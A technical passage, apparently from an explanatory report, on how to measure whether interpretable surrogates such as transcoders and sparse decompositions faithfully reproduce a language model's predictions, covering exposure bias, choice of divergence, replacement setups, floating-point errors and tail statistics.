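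*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion. He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a Wikipedia dataset and had it continue four kinds of prefix: real articles, its own samples, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors compounded, continuations of its own samples should have been clearly worse than continuations of real articles, but the researchers saw no noticeable difference with 100-word prefixes. The model even wrote fairly good text after shuffled prefixes, an ability they called self-recovery.

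They then quantified the comparison by dividing the quality of continuations after real prefixes by the quality after the model's own prefixes. A ratio above 1 means that continuations were worse after the model's own text. With BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. To check that the method could detect damage, they replaced the model's prefixes with shuffled ones, and the ratio rose from 1.06 at 20 words to 1.10 at 60.

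He and colleagues also computed a ratio much like D_Q/D_P, using an existing language model as the target. It came to about 1.01 or 1.02, which would be an excess of 1–2%, far below the 39% that Arora and colleagues found for sampling. The choice of distance probably explains some of the gap. He and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. It can never exceed 0.69 nats, so a few very bad prefixes can't dominate the average as they can with KL divergence. The texts also differed in length, and a 60-word prefix leaves little time for slow drift to show. Both papers study small models from before 2020 trained on human text, and neither shows what happens when a surrogate generates thousands of tokens.

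### A recent test on distilled models

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure bias in distillation. Distillation is a closer analogy because the target, the teacher's next-token distribution, is known exactly. The models answered questions about images. The teachers had 7–8 billion parameters and the students had about 1–2 billion.

Chen and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples with reference answers of more than 100 tokens. They added up the KL divergence from teacher to student twice, once with prefixes from the reference answers and once with prefixes the student had written. The gap between the two totals widened with length, but this alone doesn't show that errors compound, because two totals that grow at different constant rates also move apart.

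The excess error, measured relative to teacher-written prefixes, is more informative. It rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%, both for students that learned from the teacher's probabilities and for students that learned only from reference answers. At later positions, the divergence was therefore about 1.3 times as large on the student's text as on the teacher's text, but the errors did not keep compounding.

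If an interpretable surrogate behaved the same way, a researcher who measured 0.01 nats per token on the original's text should expect about 0.013 on the surrogate's. That correction is modest, but it may not apply. Answers of about 100 tokens are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands. A student is also a complete smaller network, whereas a surrogate keeps most of the original's layers and replaces a few parts, which usually learn from activations that the original produces on existing text. Prefixes written by the surrogate may produce unfamiliar activations that the replacement parts reconstruct badly. However, the remaining layers may preserve some of the original's ability to recover from errors. The surrogates of Hu and colleagues, which kept the original's attention layers, wrote coherent answers of several thousand tokens, which would be surprising if their errors compounded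 severely.

Reports of excess error should also give the baseline, because a surrogate that diverges by 2 nats per token on both kinds of text has an excess of 0% but is still a bad surrogate. The excess can be negative if the surrogate happens to write text on which it matches the original well. Arora and colleagues treat l·ε(l) as a lower limit on the regret, but Chen and colleagues measured negative values.

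### When no surrogate of the chosen kind can match the original

Sparse replacement parts generally can't reproduce the original exactly, whatever their weights. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the class of models a researcher allows does not contain the target. The class might be every surrogate with transcoders of a given width and sparsity. Some member of the class comes closest to the original, but training may produce a worse one. Theorists ask how many times worse, and whether that factor grows with the length of the text.

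Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyze whether errors compound in models trained on next-token prediction with samples from the target. They cite an earlier theorem showing that, if the model class contains the target, the error over whole texts shrinks with the number of training texts and depends on text length only through the size of the class. If the class does not contain the target, they prove that the trained model's error can be larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to length. Xu and colleagues prove that no such factor appears in the same setting.

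The two results use different distances. Rohatgi and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no outcome. When P and Q are close, it is about half the KL divergence. At the Feynman position it is 0.00043, against a KL divergence of 0.00085. Its square root is never smaller than the total variation, so it limits the gap in any behaviour score between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues use KL divergence over whole texts, which has no upper limit.

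An example adapted from a proof by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how both theorems can be true. The original has exactly one answer to each prompt, and every answer has 100 tokens. Of the prompts, 0.1% are in Latin and 23% ask for a list. The class contains only two surrogates:

- The Latin-failing surrogate matches the original perfectly except on Latin prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1.
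- The list-slipping surrogate matches perfectly except on prompts that ask for a list, where it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time and then continues correctly.

| Averaged over all prompts | Latin-failing | List-slipping |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence over whole answers (nats) | 0.230 | 0.051 |
| Squared Hellinger distance over whole answers | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, summed token by token | 0.137 | 0.049 |
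| Share of answers that differ from the original's | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Next-token training minimises KL divergence, so it selects the list-slipping surrogate. This is the best member of the class by that measure, as Xu and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect, but by squared Hellinger distance it is about 24 times worse than the best one. KL divergence counts the Latin failure again at each of the 100 tokens, while squared Hellinger distance here compares whole answers, and an answer that is already wrong can't become more wrong as a whole. If the answers had 200 tokens, the Latin failure would add twice as much KL divergence. Training would then tolerate list errors on twice as many prompts to avoid it, so the factor grows with answer length.

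The table also shows why switching to another per-token loss doesn't help, since the list-slipping surrogate still looks better when we add squared Hellinger distance token by token. Xu and colleagues trace the difference between the theorems to the chain rule, which is exact for KL divergence but not for squared Hellinger distance, so the summed per-token distances can exceed the whole-text value by a factor of up to T.

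They conclude that the amplification is an artefact of the metric. Whether a researcher should agree depends on what the surrogate is for. Someone who wants as many answers as possible to match would prefer the Latin-failing surrogate, and KL divergence would be the wrong metric for them. Someone who studies rare behaviour would be right to reject that surrogate. The KL result also assumes that the original never gives a token more than a fixed multiple of the surrogate's probability. Without this assumption, the KL divergence can be infinite for every member of the class. Even with it, the error from having too few training texts grows in proportion to length, and Xu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable.

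In both theorems, "amplification" compares the surrogate that training selected with the best one available, so neither theorem describes what a finished surrogate does during a rollout. A researcher who already has a surrogate can measure its divergence directly, and the theorems can then help explain a poor result. Rohatgi and colleagues' result implies that poor rollouts don't prove the architecture is inadequate, since next-token training may have missed a much better surrogate of the same size and sparsity. Xu and colleagues' result implies that a high KL divergence after next-token training on plenty of the original's own text does point to the limits of the class.

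Both results assume that training finds the lowest next-token loss on text sampled from the target. Many SAEs and transcoders instead minimise reconstruction error on human-written text, so the theorems don't cover them.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the factor is avoidable in principle. One of their methods samples whole texts from the original and maximises the average of ln( P(x) + Q(x) ). This requires the original's probabilities, which surrogate researchers always have. A text to which the surrogate assigns almost no probability then lowers the score by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, relative to a perfect match, instead of by 230 nats for a Latin answer. In the example, this objective selects the surrogate that fails on Latin. Rohatgi and colleagues expect the method to be impractical for training.

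### Training on the surrogate's own text

A more practical remedy is to train on the prefixes that the learner will encounter. DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011, does this in rounds. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. Training therefore reduces the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If that rate is ε, the learner makes Tε mistakes over T steps, so mistakes grow linearly with T rather than quadratically.

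On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models. The student writes a text, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each position in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text never learns to recover from its own mistakes. It also says that partial rollouts are enough for training, because the teacher's signal is available at every token. The method has become common. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2 and DeepSeek-V4. A surrogate could learn this way, with the original model as its teacher.

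Chen and colleagues give direct evidence that a limited form of this training reduces drift. At each position of a reference answer, they sampled four next tokens from the student and trained it to match the teacher's prediction for the token after each. This trained the student on prefixes only one token away from the reference. Its excess error stayed between −10% and 10%, compared with around 30% for ordinary distillation, and its average benchmark score rose from 65.0 to 66.4.

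Fully on-policy training did worse on the same benchmarks. A student trained on its own complete answers, using a method called GKD, scored 62.7, and training took 962 hours, compared with 504 for the one-token version. Chen and colleagues suggest that the student's answers were often wrong and so made poor training data. They don't report excess error for GKD, so we don't know whether the student drifted less despite its lower score.

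*Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* identifies a related problem. When a student writes text that the teacher would hardly ever produce, the teacher's predictions after that text can become noisy, and the mismatch between the two models can then grow from one training round to the next. This compounding happens over the course of training rather than within a text. The paper proposes training another model to write the rollouts. Noisy predictions are less of a problem for a surrogate in one respect, because a surrogate should do whatever the original does, even after strange prefixes, whereas a distilled student should give good answers. But a surrogate with limited capacity may use it on text that the original would never write.

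Many on-policy methods minimise reverse KL, which introduces another risk. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL puts little direct penalty on kinds of teacher output that the student never explores. Suppose the original refuses 10% of requests, and the surrogate never refuses but otherwise writes the same texts in the same proportions. The reverse KL over whole texts is only 0.105 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. A researcher could not use this surrogate to study refusals, and its own rollouts would give little sign that they were missing. It is therefore important to measure the divergence on the original's text as well after on-policy training.

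Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor proportional to the length T is unavoidable for some training methods of this kind. Their theorem covers any method that fixes the model's behaviour one position at a time, using the original's behaviour up to that position and the behaviour already fixed for earlier positions. This includes ordinary next-token training when each position has its own parameters. It also includes Forward, an interactive method that trains a separate policy for each step on the situations its earlier policies lead to. For every such method, there is a class of models and an original for which the method's expected squared Hellinger error exceeds that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to T.

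In that construction, however, the best member's error is 2^(−T). For 100 tokens this is about 10⁻³⁰, and an error a hundred times larger would still be far too small to detect. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that surrogates with errors of realistic size suffer such an increase. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods outside this definition can do better.

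## Choosing the text and the replacement setup for a per-token test

Before measuring per-token fidelity, researchers have to choose a text, a measure and a way of inserting the replacement parts. These choices can change the result more than tenfold. In one comparison described below, similar transcoders raised a small model's loss by about 0.2 nats in one setup and by about 3 nats in another. The right choices depend on what researchers want to claim about the original model.

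### What the surrogate is for

Some researchers only want to explain one prediction, such as why the original completed a certain prompt with a certain token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with a cross-layer transcoder that stands in for all of a model's MLPs. Its outputs are imperfect, so they compute an error term for each layer and each position in the prompt:

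error term = original MLP output − transcoder output

If a replacement model adds the transcoder's error terms back in and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed on a prompt, it gives exactly the original's next-token probabilities on that prompt. Its KL divergence from the original is then zero however poor the transcoder is, so the divergence doesn't measure how good the explanation is.

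A more useful test is how much of the explanation depends on the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues trace the paths of influence that lead to the predicted token. Their replacement score is the share of that influence that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error term. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for transcoders trained separately for each layer. Another prompt, written in garbled spelling, asked for password-stealing software. The divergence was zero there too, but almost everything active on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

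Identical outputs don't guarantee identical mechanisms. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an activation in the original model and its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects in the replacement could be badly wrong.

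An explanation of one prediction needs fidelity only at that prediction, even when the surrogate has no error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studies circuits in models of four sizes and compares each surrogate with its original only on the prompts and at the positions to be explained. The smallest model's surrogate had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. This supports explanations of those predictions, but it doesn't show that the surrogate could generate a whole answer.

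Without error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' best surrogate of an 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50% of prompts. They had chosen only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The gap between 98.7% and 50% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the prompts as well as the quality of the surrogates.

Claims about what a surrogate would write need a stricter test without error terms, because computing those terms requires the original's MLP outputs at every step, and adding them all back turns the surrogate into the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a test without error terms for an image generator, which builds a picture in several steps, each starting from the result of the last. The researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders and generated images for 512 prompts. They did this because a small error in each part can grow over 16 layers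 and four steps into a visibly different image. For a language model, the equivalent is a test on prefixes that the surrogate generates.

### Whose text to use

Researchers usually test on corpus text because it is easy to obtain and different groups can use the same passages. The test shows whether the surrogate predicts that kind of text as the original does, so the corpus should resemble the text on which researchers will use the surrogate.

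A replacement part may be used on different text from the text it was trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on the base GPT-4o model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations in further-trained versions of the model. Both the text and the model had changed, so a good score on pretraining documents would be weak evidence of fidelity on the conversations.

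The length of the text also matters. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 64-token contexts in all their experiments. Delisle and Tan measured how much splicing degraded each model's predictions, using 256 sequences per model with about 70 predictions in each. Neither test covers predictions made after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

Text sampled from the original shows how the surrogate handles what the original writes, including text the surrogate might never write itself, such as refusals. The forward KL divergence over whole texts also requires samples from the original. Researchers can generate these samples once and reuse them for every surrogate.

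A per-token test should average only over the tokens that the original model generated, because the prompt is given in any rollout. If the divergence is 0.002 nats per token on a 900-token prompt and 0.03 on the 100-token answer, the average over all 1,000 tokens is 0.0048, less than a sixth of the divergence on the answer.

Running the test on text that the surrogate generated shows how well it matches the original after its own mistakes. Both models score this text, as in on-policy distillation. Researchers must generate new text for each surrogate, and the test can't reveal behaviour that the surrogate never produces.

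A low divergence on the surrogate's text can also be misleading. If the surrogate gets stuck repeating a phrase, the original will probably predict the repetition too, so the divergence will be low even though the text is useless.

Claims about generated text are therefore best tested on outputs from both models, given the same prompts. If the divergences at each position are about equal on both sets of outputs, the original's text is adequate for testing similar surrogates and takes less computation. Otherwise, each surrogate needs to be tested on its own text.

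### Why KL divergence is safer than loss

A surrogate can give one token of the text too little probability and another too much, and the resulting changes in loss can cancel because they have opposite signs. KL divergence is never negative, so its values at different tokens can't cancel. In the made-up example below, the text contains the words "rain" and "tomorrow", and the models assign probability to one alternative for each.

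| Word in the text | Alternative | Original's probability for the word | Surrogate's probability for the word | Change in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | snow | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.693 | 0.144 |
| tomorrow | today | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.693 | 0.382 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0.263 |

The surrogate would generate "snow" 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the original, and "today" 20% of the time rather than 60%, even though its loss looks perfect.

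*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits. The log-probabilities of individual tokens appeared to shift up and down symmetrically relative to the full-precision model, and such shifts leave the average loss unchanged. Benchmark accuracy likewise changed by at most about 2% across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. On one large multiple-choice benchmark, the rate of switching had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence.

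Per-token increases and decreases in loss can cancel in the average for any surrogate, but they may not be evenly balanced in every one. Sparse replacement parts usually raise the average loss. Delisle and Tan measured increases of 0.08 to 0.24 nats when they spliced a single SAE into each of nine models. Average loss therefore detects some of the damage these parts do, though it can still miss the changes that cancel.

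KL divergence is also more precise than the loss increase on the original's own text, where the two have the same expected value. At the Feynman position, the change in loss is nearly always about +0.043 or −0.043, depending on which word the original writes, but the average is only 0.00085. Estimating that average to within 10% from sampled words would take about 240,000 such positions. The KL formula gives the average from a single position because it uses the probabilities of all the words.

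However, the formula requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* computes KL divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of those tokens to add up to 1 can hide faults elsewhere. The surrogate that writes a stray character 1% of the time would look perfect, since it lowers all its other probabilities by the same proportion and rescaling reverses that.

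### One layer or all of them

A researcher who replaces several layers must also decide what the later replacement parts read. Bushnaq and colleagues compared three setups for the four MLPs of their small model:

- **Single layer:** replace one MLP at a time and average the results.
- **Clean inputs:** replace all four MLPs, but let each replacement read the activations that the original computed.
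- **Errors passed on:** replace all four MLPs, and let each replacement read activations that the earlier ones have already distorted.

Only the third setup matters for rollouts, because it is the only one that gives a surrogate that can run without the original model. The clean-input setup needs the original to run alongside the surrogate and supply the activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders in each setup to minimise the KL divergence between the final outputs, then tested them in the other setups as well. The figures are increases in loss, in nats.

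| Training setup | Tested in the same setup | Tested in a different setup |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four replaced) |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (errors passed on) |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean inputs) |

The parameter decomposition scored between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three setups. It was trained with random and adversarially chosen combinations of its pieces removed, so its training already covered many partial replacements. In some setups, the best transcoders trained for that setup did better than the decomposition.

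Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors passed on had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. When the researchers supplied clean inputs, the expected mistakes were missing and the compensation itself became an error. Something similar probably happened with the transcoders trained on clean inputs, because that training also rewards the combined output rather than each copy separately. The choice of setup would matter much less if each transcoder had simply learned to copy its MLP.

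The transcoders trained one layer at a time could not learn such compensation. Four times their single-layer increase in loss is 0.52–0.76 nats, not far below the 0.56–0.99 nats measured with all four in place. Most of the extra loss may therefore be the sum of four separate errors.

Hu and colleagues looked for compensation differently. They replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer, and the KL divergence was always lower than with all the layers replaced. If later parts had relied on correcting the mistakes of earlier ones, some of these partial surrogates might have done worse than the full one. Researchers can run this check on a finished surrogate without further training.

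Compensation is acceptable if the surrogate only has to write the same text as the original, since it doesn't matter which layer corrects an error. But it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to say what a particular MLP does, because a transcoder that corrects its neighbours' errors is computing something the MLP doesn't. A surrogate meant for both purposes should do well when errors are passed from layer to layer, and not much worse with clean inputs.

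### Parameter decomposition as a worked example

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their full decomposition under six masking rules. Most rules depend on the importance, from 0 to 1, that the helper network gives each piece, and all leave out the remainder. The table gives the surrogate's loss under each rule and the point in the original's training that matches that loss, called pretraining compute recovered.

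| What the mask keeps | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| A random share of each piece, at least its importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

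The gap between a loss of 2.71 and 2.72 is small, but closing it took the last 17.6% of the original model's training compute. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end. Between 8.0% and 9.4% of training, the loss fell by 0.03 nats, so an improvement of 0.01 took about half a percent of the total compute. The same improvement at the end took more than 30 times as much. What the model learned in that last stretch barely affected the average loss, but it may include rare facts or skills that matter for only a few tokens.

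The 82.4% figure describes a surrogate with all the pieces in place, which is no simpler to study than the original. An explanation that uses only the pieces with some importance corresponds to 11.8%. (The figures of 0.32–0.42 nats in the setup comparison come from the same masking rule but exceed the 0.23 here, so results from the two experiments should not be mixed.)

Gao and colleagues introduced this way of judging loss because loss recovered had made SAEs look better than they were. When they spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was equivalent to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

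Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8–27% for a whole model favourably with Gao and colleagues' 10% for one layer of GPT-4, but they caution that the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute. If a model has trained far past its period of rapid improvement, its loss curve is flatter, so the same small increase in loss corresponds to losing a larger share of its training compute. Compute recovered also has the weaknesses of loss, since a surrogate with a loss of 2.84 need not resemble the original at 27% of its training and may fail on different tokens.

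The random masks test whether the pieces scored as unimportant can be removed. For a harsher test, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst mask. They kept each piece's mask value at or above its importance score and, within that limit, adjusted the values step by step to make the KL divergence from the original as large as possible. Such a test is useful because two pieces may cancel each other. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so neither is unimportant.

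| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave every token in the 50,277-token vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the surrogate is therefore worse than a uniform guess, because it gives very low probability to tokens the original would be likely to write. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, though they argue that complete robustness isn't desirable. With thousands of pieces to adjust, a search can line up many tiny effects that would normally cancel, so failure under a long search doesn't prove that the importance scores are wrong. But they found adversarial masks important when they traced which pieces mattered to individual predictions.

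The study's only evidence about rollouts is its side-by-side samples of generated text, which were not entirely nonsensical even after 20 steps of adversarial search. Reading these samples can show whether a surrogate produces gibberish, but not whether it makes a certain claim twice as often as the original. Measuring that would take many samples per prompt and a way to score them.

### When reconstruction and KL divergence disagree

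An October 2026 study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, shows how much a ranking of surrogates can depend on the measure. The researchers built a simple surrogate from the original model's own MLPs by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP at each position, typically 32, 64 or 128, and setting the rest to zero. With this change alone, the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the original outputs less well than a constant average would have, and the KL divergence was high.

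The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, and the result held for other models. But the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs much better. Further corrections to the pruned neurons improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. This is possible because an MLP's output can vary in directions that have little effect on later layers.

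But the comparison was uneven. The linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, using the same web-text dataset that supplied the test, whereas standard transcoders are trained to reconstruct activations. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition also beat standard transcoders at every level of sparsity, but it no longer had a clear lead once they trained the transcoders on KL divergence too. A fairer test of the pruned neurons would give the transcoders the same extra training.

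*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also includes a test that does not depend on that training, which measures how each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons with no correction matched this response at least as well as transcoders did. However, in attribution graphs for 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons at the usual levels of sparsity.

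A researcher who needs a surrogate that predicts like the original should therefore choose by KL divergence rather than by reconstruction score. A researcher who wants to trace a prediction through the layers also has reason to look at the replacement score and the effects of perturbations.

### Numerical errors in small KL values

When two models are very close, rounding can make the computed KL divergence inaccurate. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the surrogate gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms in the KL formula are −0.00009999 and +0.00010001, which sum to 0.00000002. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores the logarithm of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.00000003, which is larger than the divergence itself. The computed value may therefore be far too large, zero or negative.

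Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured such errors in a widely used machine-learning library. Using 16-bit arithmetic, they compared a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to two copies quantized to 8 bits. The library's standard function understated the average divergence by 19% for one copy, with negative values at 30% of the tokens, and by 4% for the other, with negative values at 12%. With its default averaging, which divides by the number of vocabulary entries as well as the number of tokens, the function returned exactly zero.

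Errors of this size don't matter for a surrogate whose true divergence is 0.1 nats, but they do when showing that a surrogate is close enough to guarantee similar long texts, which can require a divergence of 0.00002 nats per token, or when measuring the effect of one small part of the surrogate. When Yang and colleagues quantized a single layer at a time, the true divergences were between 0.00004 and 0.0003 nats, and the standard function reported a negative average for 24 of the 28 layers.

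Circuit researchers often score a connection inside a model by how much KL divergence removing it causes. Yang and colleagues found that 19% to 59% of these scores were wrong when computed in 32-bit arithmetic in three tests on GPT-2 models, mostly because the error exceeded their 10% threshold. The 1,000 highest scores were unaffected. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in the largest of these models were correct.

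A common remedy is to replace negative values with zero. This leaves the positive errors in place, so it can push the average too high. Switching to more precise arithmetic after computing the probabilities doesn't help much either, because the stored probabilities are already rounded. Yang and colleagues instead start from the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and use a rearranged formula:

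KL(P‖Q) = Σ [ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) − P(x) + Q(x) ]

The added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the total is unchanged, but no single term can be negative. In the two-token example, each term is 0.00000001, so no large terms have to cancel. Computing each term from the difference between the two models' logits keeps small differences accurate. On the quantized models, this reproduced a 64-bit reference calculation at every token. For most surrogate tests, converting both sets of logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax should be enough.

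Calculating the divergence accurately can't remove differences that arise while the models run. Yang and colleagues compared a model with itself, first generating token by token with stored intermediate results, then processing the whole text in a single pass. The true KL divergence was below 0.000000001 nats in 32-bit arithmetic but about 0.001 nats in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. A researcher who uses bfloat16 and runs the original one way and the surrogate the other therefore can't attribute a divergence of 0.001 nats to the replacement parts.

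## Finding the few tokens where the models differ most

An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token can come from a small difference at every position or from a large difference at a few. These cases affect generated text differently and need tests of different lengths, so researchers should report the distribution of the per-token divergence as well as its mean. They can then test whether the largest disagreements matter by generating text with the surrogate but taking the tokens at those positions from the original model.

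### Two surrogates with the same average

The two-word surrogate diverges from its original by 0.01 nats at every position, because it picks one of two equally suitable words 57% of the time instead of 50%. A hypothetical lapsing surrogate matches the original exactly at 999 positions out of 1,000. At the remaining position, the original gives one token a probability of 1, but the surrogate gives it 0.000045. The divergence there is 10 nats, so the average over all 1,000 positions is also 0.01 nats.

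| | Two-word surrogate | Lapsing surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean divergence (nats) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 10 |
| Share of the total from the top 1% of positions | 1% | 100% |
| Expected mismatches per 1,000 tokens | 70 | 1 |
| Chance that a 1,000-token text has no mismatch | practically 0 | 37% |

The last two rows assume a maximal coupling at each token, which makes the models agree as often as their probabilities allow. The two-word surrogate first departs from the original's text after about 14 tokens on average, and the lapsing surrogate after about 1,000. The mean therefore doesn't determine how often texts diverge. The number of mismatches doesn't measure their harm either, since swapping "but" for "however" 70 times may matter less than leaving out one minus sign.

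The lapsing surrogate is also much harder to test. If a researcher checks 300 positions chosen at random, the probability of missing every lapse is 0.999^300, or 0.74, in which case the measured divergence is 0. With probability 0.22 the sample contains one lapse, and the measured average is 0.033, more than three times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but most tests this short underestimate the divergence.

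One position is enough for the two-word surrogate, but the surrogate that lapses needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse, and about 100,000 to estimate the mean to within about 10%. With 18,000 positions, roughly the number Delisle and Tan used for each model, the estimate would typically be off by about a quarter.

A standard error bar does not reveal this problem. Many people compare quantized models with a llama.cpp tool that, according to its documentation, *Perplexity*, calculates the uncertainty of the mean by assuming that per-token divergences follow a Gaussian distribution. In the 74% of samples without a lapse, every value is 0, so the error bar is 0 too.

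The number of prompts matters as well as the number of tokens, because a surrogate may fail only on certain prompts. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a compressed copy on 6,531 tokens from the original's answers to 15 prompts. The models' top choices differed at 1.9% of positions, and all the differences were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation. If the copy made a serious error at one position in 1,000 on every kind of prompt, this test would almost certainly have caught one. But if all its serious errors came on one prompt in 100, a test with 15 prompts would have an 86% chance of missing them.

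### What to report besides the mean

A useful report gives the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and the share of the total that comes from the top 1% of positions. The share matters because percentiles can miss a rare fault, as the 99th percentile does for the lapsing surrogate.

Most published percentiles describe quantized models. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists them for 11 compressed versions of one of Meta's models. These two have similar means:

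| Divergence (nats) | 44.0 GB version | 41.7 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.217 | 0.244 |
| Median | 0.067 | 0.099 |
| 99th percentile | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Maximum | 24.2 | 25.8 |

The larger version looks slightly closer to the original up to the 99th percentile. But at one position in 1,000, its divergence is at least 11.7 nats, more than twice the figure for the smaller version. If the original gave a token a probability of 1, a divergence of 11.7 nats would mean that the compressed model gave that token a probability below 1 in 100,000. A 1,000-token answer would contain about one position with a divergence this large.

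The percentiles also show the minimum share of the total divergence that comes from the tail. In the larger version, 0.1% of positions have a divergence of at least 11.7 nats, and the next 0.9% have at least 2.1. Together they contribute at least 0.001 × 11.7 + 0.009 × 2.1, or 0.031 nats, to the mean of 0.217, so the top 1% of positions account for at least 14% of the total. For the smaller version, the minimum is 10%.

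Such reversals may be uncommon. *ApexQuant* (2026), which compares quantization methods, reports that the mean and the 99.9th percentile agreed on the two leading methods in seven of eight comparisons. Tail percentiles are unreliable for ranking models that are all very close to the original, and are more useful for finding failures to investigate than for choosing the best model.

Divergence can have a tail even when a model is compared with itself. In llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3 8B run in two 16-bit number formats, the mean divergence was 0.000025 nats, but the 99.9th percentile was 0.0008 and the maximum was 0.012, nearly 500 times the mean. Researchers should therefore compare a surrogate's tail with the noise floor's tail, not only with the noise floor's mean.

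Storing only each model's most likely tokens can distort the largest divergences. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calculates that a full distribution over one model's 248,320 tokens takes about 485 kilobytes per position, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. If a token on the original's list is missing from the other model's list, researchers have to assign it a minimum probability to keep the divergence finite.

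Suppose that minimum is one in a million and the original is certain of the missing token. The calculation gives 13.8 nats whether the surrogate's true probability for the token was one in 10,000 (9.2 nats) or one in 10 billion (23 nats). A cluster of identical values at the top of the distribution suggests this problem. It is safer to store the surrogate's probabilities for the original's top tokens, whatever their rank in the surrogate, and combine the rest into one remainder.

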